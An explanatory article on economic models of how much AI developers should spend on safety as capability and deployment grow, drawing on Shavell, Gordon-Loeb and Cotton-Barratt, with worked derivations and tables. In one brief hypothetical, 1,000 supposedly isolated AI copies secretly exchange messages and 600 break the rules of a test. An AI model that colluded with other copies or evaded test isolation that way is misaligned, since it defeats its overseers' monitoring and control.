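# Comparative-statics models of AI safety investment

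## What a comparative-statics model of AI safety spending is

A comparative-statics model of AI safety spending is a small optimisation problem. The modeller adds the cost of preventing harm from an AI system to the harm that remains, finds the level of spending that minimises the sum, then changes one condition and finds the new level. Economists call the method comparative statics because it compares the two levels and leaves out the movement between them.

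Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is more capable than its last one, and expects customers to use it a hundred times as much. In the simplest comparative-statics model, the developer should spend ten times as much on preventing harm if only use has grown, and more than that if each failure has also become more harmful. One reason to spend a hundred times as much is that there will be a hundred times as many occasions for something to go wrong. But safety training that the developer pays for once protects every use, which is a reason not to increase spending at all.

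### The basic problem

The developer takes some quantities as given, and these are the parameters: the system's capability, θ, and its deployment, N, counted in uses. It sets one quantity itself, safety spending s, which is the choice variable. Two relationships connect them. The failure probability p(s,θ) is the chance that one use causes the harm in question, and L(θ) is the loss from each failure. The objective is the total that the developer wants to make as small as possible:

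s + N·p(s,θ)·L(θ)

The first term is money spent on safety and the rest is the expected loss. The optimum, s*, is the value of s that minimizes the total.

"Expected" here means weighted by probability. A decision-maker who minimises this sum is risk-neutral, and considers a 10 per cent chance of paying $100,000 as bad as a certain payment of $10,000 (the example is from Shavell's 2002 *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*). Someone who dreads a large loss out of proportion to its size would spend more than the formula implies, which matters if the harm is a catastrophe.

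Shavell's example has three levels of care and an accident that costs 100. The table shows his figures, with a last column recalculated for an accident that costs 200.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Total cost if the loss is 100 | Total cost if the loss is 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 30 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 13 | 23 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 14 | 22 |

When the loss is 100, moderate care is best. Going from no care to moderate care costs 3 and saves 5 in expected losses. Going from moderate to high care would reduce accidents further, but it costs another 3 and saves only 2. When the loss is 200, that last step saves 4 and still costs 3, so high care becomes best. The comparative-static result is that a larger loss can justify more care. It does not always do so, because moderate care is best for any loss between 60 and 150. A rise from 70 to 140, for example,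 does not change the best level of care.

A developer can adjust its safety budget in much finer steps than these, but the same reasoning applies. It should spend one more unit if doing so would save more than one unit of expected loss, and it has spent too much if the last unit saved less than one. The best level is therefore the one at which one more unit of spending saves exactly one unit of expected loss. Economists call this the first-order condition. A level that meets it gives the lowest total of spending and expected loss only if spending has diminishing returns, so that each further unit saves less than the one before.

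The simplest formula with that property is p = 1/s, for s of at least 1 (a probability cannot exceed one). The total becomes s + NL/s. At any level s, one more unit of spending lowers the expected loss by about NL/s², and this saving equals one unit when s² = NL. So

s* = √(NL)

The product NL is the stakes. With 1,000 uses and a loss of 10 per failure, the stakes are 10,000 and the best spending is 100. One use in a hundred then fails, so the ten failures cost 100 and the total, including the spending, is 200. Spending either 50 or 200 would raise the total to 250.

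If use grows a hundredfold, to 100,000, and nothing else changes, the stakes are 1,000,000. The two simple answers to the developer's question then both give a total cost of 10,100. Leaving spending at 100 results in an expected loss of 10,000, while raising spending a hundredfold to 10,000 reduces the expected loss to 100. The best spending, 1,000, has a total cost of only 2,000.

Each use is now ten times safer, but there are a hundred times as many uses, so the expected number of failures rises from 10 to 100. The developer made the best available choice both times, though an observer who counted only incidents might conclude that it had grown careless.

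In this example, capability affects only the loss per failure. If the new model can also do four times as much damage when it fails, the stakes are 4,000,000 and the best spending is 2,000, twenty times the original budget. Capability may well change the failure probability too, and the square root comes from the choice of 1/s, so the tenfold figure is only as reliable as that formula.

### What the comparison leaves out

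Baumol's encyclopedia article *Statics and Dynamics in Economics* describes the method through a firm whose tax rate changes. The economist works out the firm's settled output under the old rate and under the new one, and disregards what happens in between. The developer's model likewise has a total of 200 before use grows and 2,000 after, and leaves out how long it takes to hire a safety team or build new tests. If use grows a hundredfold within a month and spending takes a year to catch up, the developer's losses are far above either optimum for much of that year, and the comparison omits those losses.

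The result is conditional, not a forecast. If N rises from 1,000 to 100,000, the best s rises from 100 to 1,000. Predicting whether and when N will rise requires other evidence.

Leaving out the path is harmless only if the path leads to the new resting point. Samuelson called the link between the path and the resting point the correspondence principle, and Baumol illustrates it with a city in decline. Slow income growth drives middle-class residents to the suburbs, and their departure slows growth further, so part of each period's growth rate carries over into the next. If G is the growth that comes from outside causes and c is the fraction that carries over, the resting point is G/(1 − c). If G is 2 per cent and c is one half, growth settles at 4 per cent, and raising G to 3 per cent lifts it to 6 per cent. If c is 1.5, the same rise in G moves the resting point from −4 to −6 per cent,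 as if better outside conditions hurt the city. That conclusion is wrong because, when c is above one, the city moves away from the resting point and never settles there. The problem hardly arises for a single developer that minimises its own costs, since it can simply choose s*, but it matters when several firms react to each other.

### Where the method comes from

Economists used comparative statics before it had a name. In 1838 Cournot showed that a monopolist facing a higher tax on each unit sold would produce less and charge more. The modern method dates from two books, John Hicks's *Value and Capital* (1939) and Paul Samuelson's *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947). Hicks may have developed it first, but Backhouse (2015), in *Revisiting Samuelson's Foundations of Economic Analysis*, judges that Samuelson's book came to define how most economists theorised. Samuelson wanted statements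 that evidence could in principle refute, and he saw that many of them follow from assuming only that somebody is maximising or minimising something. Part of the idea came from physics. His teacher E. B. Wilson had remarked in lectures that the fall in a gas's volume when pressure rises is more a theorem about the shape of certain mathematical surfaces than a fact about gases. Samuelson reasoned that the same theorem would hold for firms and consumers.

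The sum that a safety planner minimises comes from the economics of accidents. Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner opened the subject in the early 1970s with largely informal work. According to *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort*, the first formal model of accident law was in Brown (1973), *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability*. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard form, in which a person who may injure others chooses spending on care, x, to minimise x + p(x)h, where h is the harm from an accident. Replacing x with s and h with L, and multiplying the expected harm by the number of uses, gives the AI problem above.

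Shavell also lets people choose how often they do the risky thing, but in his model they pay for care every time. A driver who makes a hundred times as many trips should take the same care on each, so total spending on care rises a hundredfold. In the AI problem, s is a one-off measure, such as safety training, that every use shares. Wider use makes such a measure worth more, but the best total spending rises only tenfold in the example.

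Later work applied similar reasoning to computer security, most notably Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb's 2002 model of how much a firm should spend to prevent a breach. Recent papers on AI build directly on this model. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) extends it to a firm that decides at the same time how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) starts from the scaling laws of machine learning, which relate a model's errors to the amount of training data, and derives a cost formula mathematically identical to one of Gordon and Loeb's.

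### Why economists use it for AI

A developer has to set the safety budget for its next model before anyone has used that model. Records of past failures come from weaker systems in narrower use, and there may be no records of the worst kinds of failure. This makes it impossible, or nearly impossible, to estimate p and L directly.

Choi's paper shows how a modeller can proceed when the data don't establish a key assumption. Choi assumes that firms give more capable AI systems wider access to their data and more authority to act, so that a breach does more damage. The paper cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74 per cent of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary, and an IBM report that 97 per cent of organisations with AI-related security incidents lacked proper access controls. Both findings are consistent with the assumption, but Choi acknowledges that neither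 establishes that access grows with capability. Under this assumption, a better AI system can lead a firm to deploy less of it if breaches are costly enough. The effect disappears if access does not grow with capability, so a reader who doubts the conclusion knows to check that assumption.

The method also suits poor data because many of its results concern only the direction of a change. Baumol's worked example is a forester deciding when to fell a tree. The derivation shows that a higher interest rate makes earlier felling best, without using any figures for timber prices or growth rates. But the direction can be found without such figures only when all the effects point the same way. If a change brings one gain and one loss, Baumol notes, their signs alone don't show which is larger. AI capability often has opposing effects like these. In Choi's model it raises both the productivity of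 each deployed system and the damage from a breach, so the direction of the result depends on the sizes of the two effects.

Because AI changes so fast, a model of its whole path would be better than a static one if there were good data to support it. Baumol complained that economists had little evidence for the coefficients in the dynamic models of his day, even though a small change in one coefficient could turn a stable path into an explosive one. The same complaint would apply to most attempts to chart AI risk year by year. Comparing two optima requires fewer assumptions, but the evidence for them is best where the stakes are lowest. Tsoy limits the scaling-law model to lower-impact errors, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

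### What is best and what a firm will do

So far the developer has counted every loss as its own. Real developers may not, so the level of spending that would be best for everyone affected can differ from the level a firm will actually choose. Shavell calls finding the first the normative question and finding the second the descriptive question. Economists pose the normative question in terms of an imaginary planner who counts all the costs. In Shavell's table, if the law never makes injurers pay, they take no care, because care brings them a cost and no benefit, and the total cost to society is 15 when it could have been 13. If they must pay for all the harm they cause, their costs are the same as society's and they choose moderate care.

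An intermediate case is a firm that bears part of the harm. Suppose the developer in the earlier example pays for 1 per cent of the losses, through lawsuits or lost customers, while the public bears the rest. It minimises s + 0.01·NL/s, so it spends √(0.01·NL). It spends 10 when the stakes are 10,000 and 100 when they are 1,000,000, whereas the planner would spend 100 and 1,000. Both budgets grow tenfold when use grows a hundredfold, so the firm's budget remains a tenth of the right size. A developer's safety budget can therefore grow with deployment at the optimal rate and still be far too small.

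For this reason, a paper that predicts firms' choices usually needs a planner's choice to compare them with. Tsoy derives the safety investment that a market produces and compares it with the level that would maximise the industry's profits and the level that would maximise welfare in that market. The company that supplies the underlying AI model may invest less than either level, because its customers do not pay it for the full value of the safety it adds.

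The planner's answer depends on which costs and benefits the planner counts. Shavell points out that a society that wanted only to minimise car accidents might punish them very severely, while one that also valued driving would not. In the example above, a regulator who counted AI failures but ignored the cost of preventing them would never find a best level of spending, because 1/s keeps falling as s grows.

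## Choosing the variables and the functions that link them

To get an answer from the cost formula s + N·p(s,θ)·L(θ), the modeller must first decide what θ and N measure, whether losses from separate failures simply add up, and how quickly spending lowers p. Several of these decisions partly determine the answer before any optimisation.

### The units of capability

Capability has no natural unit. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a time horizon instead. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the time a human expert would need for tasks at which the system is expected to succeed half the time.

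The best index score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI. The time horizon has grown exponentially. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), a third-party summary, gives METR's current estimate of the doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days (95 per cent interval 104 to 158). At that rate, the horizon grows about sevenfold a year.

The horizon and the index describe roughly the same progress. When Epoch AI compares the two, it takes the logarithm of the horizon, which turns steady doubling into a straight line. If both trends hold, one doubling of the horizon corresponds to about five index points.

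Suppose the best safety spending is proportional to the square root of the time horizon and starts at 100 when the horizon is 15 minutes.

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index, points above the start | 0 | 14 | 28 |
| Time horizon | 15 minutes | 1.8 hours | 12.6 hours |
| Best spending | 100 | 267 | 711 |

The horizon and the index lead to the same recommended budget on any given date. But an analyst who uses the horizon would report that spending should grow more slowly than capability, because each extra hour of horizon raises the recommended budget by about 109 in the first year and 41 in the second. An analyst who uses the index would report that spending should grow faster than capability, because each extra point raises the budget by 12 in the first year and 32 in the second.

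The sign of ds\*/dθ does not depend on which index measures capability. If a new index φ = g(θ) rises whenever θ rises, then ds\*/dφ equals ds\*/dθ divided by g′(θ), and g′(θ) is positive. The claim that more capable systems call for more spending therefore holds under any such index, but the claim that spending should grow faster than capability may hold under one index and fail under another.

Percentages are even less reliable. According to the dashboard site Globaia, the index scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models are meaningful. A rise from 150 to 164 is 9 per cent, but if the scale had put the same two models at 30 and 50, the same advance would be 28 per cent. An elasticity of spending with respect to the index would change just as much, even though nothing about AI or safety had changed.

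A modeller can avoid the problem by stating results in calendar time or in relation to the stakes, or by tying θ to something else in the model. In Choi's model, θ is the productive value of each unit of deployment, which gives it a fixed scale. The basic version assumes that an AI system's access to data and its authority to act rise in proportion to θ, and an appendix makes them proportional to θ^γ instead. γ can then be read as the percentage by which both grow when productivity rises by 1 per cent. Without a fixed scale, relabelling θ could turn any positive γ into any other positive value.

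Neither published index measures danger. METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Anyone modelling harm from, say, bad medical advice would need to argue separately that the harm follows either trend.

### What deployment counts

In the basic formula, N is the number of uses. Tsoy measures use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and assumes that accidents increase in proportion to the number of tokens. Doubling the tokens therefore doubles the expected loss if safety stays the same.

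Choi uses deployment to mean how widely a firm integrates AI across its organisation. If N is this breadth and s is spending, the chance of a breach is N/(N + s), since wider integration gives attackers more ways in. The damage from a breach is proportional to N, since attackers can reach more once they are inside. The expected loss is therefore proportional to N²/(N + s). With spending of 10, doubling N from 10 to 20 raises this expression from 5 to 13.3, or about 2.7 times.

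Authority belongs in L, not N, because it affects how much damage each failure can do. A shop that lets its customer-service chatbot issue refunds can lose more from each failure, even if the chatbot handles no more conversations and no other department adopts AI. The distinction matters because different decisions control L and N. A firm can cut authority by restricting what the system may touch, without serving fewer customers. A finding that "more deployment" is dangerous may therefore call for fewer uses, narrower integration or tighter permissions, depending on how the model defines N.

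### How failures add up

Multiplying the number of copies N by the probability of failure p and the loss per failure L assumes that ten failures do ten times as much harm as one. If a developer runs 1,000 copies of a system and each has a 0.001 chance of failing, the expected number of failures is 1, whether the copies fail independently or all fail together. If each failure does the same harm, a risk-neutral decision-maker can ignore the difference.

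It cannot do so if the loss grows with the square of the number failing, as it might when many simultaneous failures overwhelm the people who would repair the damage. Suppose k failures cause a loss of k². If the copies fail independently, the expected loss is about 2. If they all fail together, there is a 0.001 chance that all 1,000 copies fail and cause a loss of 1,000,000, so the expected loss is 1,000.

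Intermediate cases follow from a formula. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two copies, the expected loss is

(Np)² + Np(1 − p)·[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

A correlation of 0.01 raises the expected loss from 2 to 12, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 102. Testing a single copy, however thoroughly, gives an estimate of p but no information about ρ.

Correlation can also reduce the expected loss. If the harm is the leak of one secret file, a second leak does no further harm. The chance that at least one copy leaks the file is 63 per cent if the copies fail independently, but 0.1 per cent if they all fail together. The modeller therefore has to specify how losses combine before judging whether correlation increases the expected loss.

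Copies of one model may fail together because they share the same training and so may respond to the same trigger in the same way. They may also influence one another. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 copies that are supposed to be isolated, but the copies find a way to exchange messages and 600 of them break the rules of the test.

The number 600 would not by itself prove correlation. If each copy had independently had a 60 per cent chance of breaking the rules, about 600 would have done so anyway. The messages would be better evidence, because they would show a channel through which one copy's behaviour could affect another's. A single test like this could not give a value of ρ for ordinary commercial use, but it would make zero a hard value to assume without argument. (Whether two safety measures fail together is a separate matter, which bears on the choice between measures.)

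### From spending to safety

The remaining function, p(s,θ), relates safety spending to the chance of failure. Economists mostly use three forms, and capability can enter each through the constants. Let v be the failure probability with no safety spending, and let a and b be positive constants that describe how well spending works.

- Power law: p = v/(1 + as)^b
- Exponential: p = v·e^(−as)
- Contest: p = N/(N + s)

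The table compares how much a developer must spend under each curve to reduce p to a given fraction of its starting value. With the constants used here, halving p for the first time costs 1 unit under the exponential and power-law curves.

| Curve | Half | A quarter | An eighth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power law, b = 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Contest, N = 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Contest, N = 10 | 10 | 30 | 70 |

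Under the exponential curve, every halving of risk costs the same. This curve fits safety measures that work as independent layers, such as a series of filters that each stop half of what reaches them. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) shows that when the layers differ, a buyer who picks the best value first gets a smaller percentage reduction in risk from each later purchase, so the curve flattens faster than an exponential.

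Under a power law, each halving requires more investment than the last. This suits safety work that consists of training on more data. Tsoy takes the cost per unit of output to be c₀ + c₁/n^β, where n is the effective number of examples used in safety training. If β is one half, halving the part that training can remove takes four times as much data, and c₀ remains however much data the developer collects. The formula also assumes that safety training never makes the model less useful, which simplifies the mathematics but will not hold for every safety measure.

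The contest form comes from models of conflict, where a contestant's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. In Choi's version, breadth of deployment takes the place of the opponent's effort. For a given N the curve is a power law with b = 1, but only the ratio of spending to deployment matters, so a firm that deploys AI ten times as widely must spend ten times as much to keep the same breach probability. With no spending, a breach is certain, which is a strong assumption for a system that may have no attackers.

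The choice of curve affects how the best spending responds to the stakes.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

The best-studied model of this kind concerns information security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, ask how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. A threat arrives with a certain probability. If it does, it succeeds with probability v, the vulnerability, unless the firm spends more on security. In the notation used here, the threat probability takes the place of N, which can now be at most 1, and L is the loss from a breach. The expected loss with no extra spending is vNL, and these are the stakes. The firm chooses s to maximise

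[v − p(s,v)]·NL − s

which amounts to minimising s + N·p(s,v)·L.

The breach probability p(s,v) has to meet three conditions:

1. Information with no vulnerability stays safe at any level of spending: p(s,0) = 0.
2. With no extra spending, the breach probability is the vulnerability itself: p(0,v) = v.
3. Spending lowers the breach probability at a decreasing rate, and enough spending brings it as close to zero as the firm likes. The curve is also smooth, in that its second derivative is continuous.

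Gordon and Loeb also assume a risk-neutral firm, a single period, a less than catastrophic loss, and a single threat whose probability the firm cannot change. They assume the firm already has some security, so even the first extra dollar helps and there is no upfront fixed cost. A later extension, *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025), lets attacks arrive in bursts.

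These conditions guarantee that the best spending, when it is above zero, rises with the potential loss NL. They do not guarantee that it rises with vulnerability, and Gordon and Loeb show this with two classes of curve. Their class I is the power law above, p = v/(1 + as)^b, with b at least 1. Setting the marginal saving equal to one gives

s\* = [(v·a·b·NL)^(1/(b+1)) − 1]/a

or zero if that is negative. Take b = 1, a = 0.00001 and NL = $400,000, which are the figures in their own example. A vulnerability of 0.5 calls for spending about $41,000, and a vulnerability of 1 calls for $100,000.

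Class II is p = v^(as+1), an exponential curve that becomes flatter as v approaches 1. With the same a and NL, the best amount to spend is about $47,000 when v is 0.5, but zero when v is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. At a vulnerability of 0.9, the first dollar of security prevents only 38 cents of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb's example of such highly vulnerable information is news that a firm is trying to sell one of its businesses. So many people know about it that even modest secrecy may cost more than it is worth.

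Lelarge shows that spending never falls as vulnerability rises if a dollar of protection reduces the breach probability at least as much for a more vulnerable system as for a less vulnerable one. The power law meets this condition, but the class II curve does not. For AI, a modeller has to decide whether safety work becomes more or less effective as systems become harder to control, because Gordon and Loeb's conditions allow either.

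### The 37 per cent bound and its exceptions

For both classes, Gordon and Loeb prove that the best level of spending is below 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the stakes. It is often far lower. For the power law with b = 1, it never exceeds 25 per cent of the stakes.

The bound holds for a wider group of curves, as Lelarge proves. Let E(s) = N·p(s)·L be the expected loss after spending s, and suppose that successive units of spending never remove a growing percentage of it. In mathematical terms, the logarithm of E is convex, so its graph lies on or above each of its tangents. By the first-order condition, the slope of E at the best level s\* is −1, so the slope of its logarithm there is −1/E(s\*). Following the tangent back to zero spending gives

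E(0) ≥ E(s\*)·e^x, where x = s\*/E(s\*)

Since s\* = x·E(s\*), spending s\* is at most x·e^(−x)·E(0). The factor x·e^(−x) has a maximum of 1/e, at x = 1, so spending cannot exceed 1/e of the stakes, E(0). A simple exponential curve can reach this limit exactly, and spending then equals the residual loss.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether every curve that meets their three conditions obeys the bound. In 2006 Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that some do not. His curves describe threats that a firm can remove completely for a price B:

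p = v·(1 − s/B)^k for s below B, and zero from there on

Suppose the stakes are 100, B is 100 and k is 2. When s is 50, one more unit of spending saves one unit of loss, so the best spending is half the stakes. The residual loss is then 25 and the total cost is 75, against 100 with no spending. Willemson takes k slightly above 2 to keep the second derivative continuous, and alters the far end of the curve so that p never reaches zero, as the original conditions require. The best spending can still be arbitrarily close to half the stakes.

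If the second derivative may jump, k can fall towards 1 and the best spending can approach 100 per cent of the stakes. In the limiting case, for example, a firm should buy a complete fix that costs 99 and prevents an expected loss of 100. As the fix nears completion, each dollar removes a larger percentage of the remaining risk, which Lelarge's condition excludes. Hausken, whom Willemson credits with the first counterexamples, departed further from the original conditions, for instance with an S-shaped curve on which early spending does little to reduce risk.

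Fixed costs can also push spending above the bound. Gordon and Loeb note that a fixed cost F adds F/(vNL) to the share of the stakes that the firm spends, if protection is still worth buying. An opponent who reacts makes a larger difference. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), a rational attacker chooses how much to invest in an attack, and a defender may do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss.

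There is little evidence about which curve is right, even for ordinary computer security. Willemson's later paper, *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, discusses Tanaka and Matsuura's study of viruses spread by email, whose results favoured class II over class I. Willemson calls this support "rather remote" because the study compared only those two classes and other curves could produce the same pattern.

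The 37 per cent figure is therefore a poor rule for AI safety budgets. Safety work may need expensive infrastructure before any spending has an effect, and it may face intelligent opponents. Gordon and Loeb also left out the case in which one investment protects many sets of information with correlated risks, as safety training does for a thousand copies of one AI model. They also consider risk-neutrality unrealistic for a catastrophic loss. The bound is still useful as a check. If an economic model's optimal spending is 60 per cent of the stakes, the modeller should be able to identify the fixed cost, the complete fix or the reacting opponent that justifies it.

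### Safety tax functions

The curves above show what spending buys at one level of capability, while Owen Cotton-Barratt's safety tax functions show how much safety a technology needs as it becomes more powerful. He suggests measuring capability and safety by the total resources invested in each, such as dollars or researcher-months. The safety tax is then the ratio of these two amounts, though the term more generally means any extra cost of making a system safe.

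Cotton-Barratt calls a problem once-and-done if people can find a solution once and keep using it. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, and fire-resistant materials protect much larger buildings than their inventors had in mind. The safety investment such a problem requires rises until someone finds the solution and then levels off. Ongoing problems, such as computer security, require ever more investment, because each advance in the technology opens new lines of attack.

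In the notation of the cost formula, with θ measured as capability investment, the modeller fixes an acceptable failure probability and finds the safety investment s that achieves it at each θ. Suppose a technology needs safety investment of 10 when θ is 100, a tax of 10 per cent. When θ reaches 1,000, a problem that only has to be solved once still needs 10, so the tax falls to 1 per cent. If the required safety investment grows in proportion to capability investment, it is 100 and the tax stays at 10 per cent. If it grows with the square of capability investment, it is 1,000 and the tax is 100 per cent.

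Many real problems combine one-time fixes with continuing burdens. Error-correcting codes still use a little extra capacity in every message, and particular security flaws often have clean fixes, but new flaws keep appearing. Cotton-Barratt expects the typical tax to start low, because a weak technology can do little harm, then peak while people are still working out how to make it safe, and finally settle at the level routine protection requires. The height of the peak probably matters most for whether competitors can agree to accept the tax, but a sudden or long peak also makes agreement harder. He judges, rather than estimates from data, that the peak for AI will come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat beyond human ability.

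Measuring capability by investment gives θ a unit, but the tax then rises when a better algorithm makes the same capability cheaper, even if the danger and the safety work are unchanged. Total investment also combines research that developers pay for once with protection that they pay for at every use, so the tax depends on how widely they deploy the technology. A problem that only has to be solved once can still require protection at every use, as with error-correcting codes.

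Since no technology is perfectly safe, Cotton-Barratt replaces the single line between safe and unsafe with a set of contours, one for each level of risk. The distance between them depends on how the risk, p, falls with safety spending, s. If p falls exponentially with s, each tenfold reduction in risk costs the same additional amount, but if p is proportional to 1/s, each one requires ten times the total spending. When people have little idea how hard a problem is, as may be true of AI safety, the contours spread out, and the same budget could be ample or far too small.

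A contour holds the risk fixed, but a developer that minimises s + N·p·L also chooses the level of risk. In the example with p = 1/s, a hundredfold increase in use lowered the best failure probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, with capability unchanged. The best spending can keep rising even when the contours are flat, because larger stakes justify moving to a contour with lower risk.

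## Deriving how the best level of defence changes with capability and deployment

Solving directly for the best spending s\*, as in the earlier examples, works only for a few convenient curves. For any smooth curve with diminishing returns, a modeller can use the first-order condition alone to find which way s\* moves.

Let m(s,θ) be the marginal effectiveness of safety spending, meaning the fall in failure probability that one more unit buys. The first-order condition is then

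N·L(θ)·m(s\*,θ) = 1

The left side is the expected loss that one more unit of spending saves, and the right side is the cost of that unit.

This condition must hold before and after a parameter changes. If N rises by 1 per cent and the budget stays the same, one more unit of spending saves 1.01 instead of 1, so the developer should spend more. As spending rises, m falls until the next unit again saves 1. The change in s\* is therefore the amount by which the parameter change moved the left side away from 1, divided by the rate at which the left side falls as spending rises.

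This calculation uses the implicit function theorem, so called because the equation determines s\* without giving an explicit formula for it. Sarver (2023), in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes*, points out that the hard part of the theorem is proving that s\* changes smoothly. The formula for the change then follows from the chain rule. Sarver also notes that the method assumes that a best level exists for every value of the parameter, the functions are smooth enough to differentiate twice, returns diminish throughout, and the best level is not at an edge such as zero.

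### More deployment

Let r be the rate at which m falls as spending rises.

1. One more use raises the left side of the condition by L·m.
2. One more unit of spending lowers it by N·L·r.
3. The two changes must cancel, so ds\*/dN = L·m/(N·L·r) = m/(N·r).

Both m and r are positive, so more deployment raises the best spending on a one-off measure such as safety training.

With p = 1/s, m is 1/s² and r is 2/s³, so the formula becomes s/(2N). At 1,000 uses and a budget of 100, each extra use justifies another 0.05 of spending. Ten extra uses, a 1 per cent rise, justify another 0.5, which is half of 1 per cent of the budget. The elasticity of spending with respect to deployment, which is the percentage change in spending for a 1 per cent change in deployment, is therefore one half.

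The formula is only accurate for small changes. Multiplying 0.05 by 99,000 extra uses gives a budget increase of 4,950, when the right increase is 900. The elasticity works better here because it is one half at every budget on this curve. A 100-fold increase in uses therefore multiplies the budget by 100 to the power of one half, which is the tenfold increase found earlier.

More generally, if p is proportional to 1/s^b, the elasticity is 1/(1 + b). Tsoy obtains the same expression for how much safety training a firm wants as its product's market grows, with b taken from the scaling law for errors. If the market grows a hundredfold, the firm wants about 22 times as much safety training when b is one half, and about 66 times as much when b is 0.1. Firms respond more when b is low, even though training is then less effective at reducing errors, because its marginal effectiveness also declines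 more slowly. A firm therefore has to add more training before the next unit stops being worth its cost.

Dividing the developer's total cost by N shows why deployment has this effect. Division by a parameter does not change which budget is best, and Sarver uses the same device for a monopolist whose market grows. The cost per use is

s/N + p(s,θ)·L(θ)

A hundredfold increase in use therefore has the same effect on the best budget as a 99 per cent cut in the price of safety work. Greater use no longer has this effect if the developer has to pay for the measure again at every use.

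### More capability

Capability can change both the loss per failure and the marginal effectiveness of spending. Let L′ be the rate at which L rises with θ, and let m′ be the rate at which m changes with θ when spending stays the same. The same steps give

ds\*/dθ = (m/r)·(L′/L + m′/m)

The factor m/r is positive, so the sign depends on the second bracket, which adds the proportional growth rates of the loss per failure and marginal effectiveness. When marginal effectiveness declines with capability, the best spending rises only if the loss per failure grows proportionally faster than marginal effectiveness declines.

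Suppose a new model makes each failure 30 per cent more costly and makes the last unit of safety spending 10 per cent less effective. That unit now saves 1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17 times as much as before, so the developer should spend more. If the last unit were instead 40 per cent less effective, it would save only 0.78 times as much, and the developer should spend less, even though each failure is more costly than before.

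The failure probability does not appear in this condition. If the new model adds failures that spending cannot prevent, so that p = 0.05 + 1/s, then with 1,000 uses and a loss of 10 per failure the expected loss rises by 500 and the best budget is still 100. In Tsoy's model, a higher cost that training cannot remove lowers safety investment, because firms with higher costs sell less and so use AI less. If the new model instead doubles the failure probability at every level of spending, so that p = 2/s, each unit of spending also prevents twice as many failures and the best budget rises to 141.

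Choi assumes that capability makes breaches more damaging and leaves their probability alone, so the condition holds. With deployment fixed at N, a breach costs κNθ, where κ measures how severe losses are in the firm's environment, and its probability is N/(N + s). Solving the first-order condition gives

s\* = N·(√(κθ) − 1)

or zero if that is negative. When κθ is 4, the firm spends N and faces a 50 per cent chance of a breach. If capability then rises 25-fold, it spends 9N and the chance falls to 10 per cent, but the expected loss still grows fivefold, from 2N to 10N. Spending here is proportional to deployment, whereas with p = 1/s it grew with the square root, because wider deployment in Choi's model makes a breach both more likely and more harmful.

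### When capability erodes the defence

A more capable system may be harder to control with the same tools. A simple way to model this is

p = 1/(1 + s/e)

where e is the spending needed to halve the failure probability, and rises with capability. If the stakes, A = N·L, stay fixed, the best spending is

s\* = √(Ae) − e

or zero if that is negative. The table shows the results for stakes of 100.

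| e | Best spending | Failure probability | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 10 | 19 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.2 | 20 | 36 |
| 25 | 25 | 0.5 | 50 | 75 |
| 64 | 16 | 0.8 | 80 | 96 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The failure probability rises steadily down the table, while spending rises and then falls. When e is small, the defence stops most failures. A slightly more capable system gets past it more often, and extra spending can prevent many of these added failures. When e is large, the defence stops few failures at any affordable price, and a further rise in e makes each unit of spending even less useful. Spending peaks when it equals e, where the failure probability is exactly one half.

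A budget of 16 is optimal both for a system that fails a fifth of the time and for one that fails four-fifths of the time, so an outsider who sees only the budget cannot tell which system the developer has. Spending can be low because there is little danger or because defence is hopeless. A developer that is minimising its costs may therefore cut spending after a capability gain even as its system gets much more dangerous. Outsiders could tell the two cases apart if the developer published the failure probability.

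A similar pattern led Gordon and Loeb to suggest that a firm may do best to concentrate on information of middling vulnerability. That is reasonable advice for a firm dividing a budget among many files, but it is more worrying when the case not worth defending is the developer's most capable model, for which the table shows no safety spending and certain failure. The minimisation assumes the model will be released, and a developer facing the last row might prefer not to release it.

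The fall in spending also depends on the stakes staying at 100. If they rise in proportion to e, the best spending is 9e and the failure probability stays at 0.1. If they rise with the square root of e, spending still falls to zero, but only when e reaches 10,000. Changing several parameters together can thus move the best spending in a clear direction when changing one does not. *Generalized monotonicity analysis* (Strulovici and Weber, 2010) gives a general method for finding such combinations.

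### How much the curve matters

The deployment result has the same direction for all smooth curves with diminishing returns, provided the best budget is above zero, but the size of the response depends on the curve. Suppose the stakes rise from 1 million to 100 million, and compare p = 1/s with the exponential curve p = exp(−0.01s).

| | Spending at 1 million | Residual loss at 1 million | Spending at 100 million | Residual loss at 100 million |
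|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1/s | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| p = exp(−0.01s) | 921 | 100 | 1,382 | 100 |

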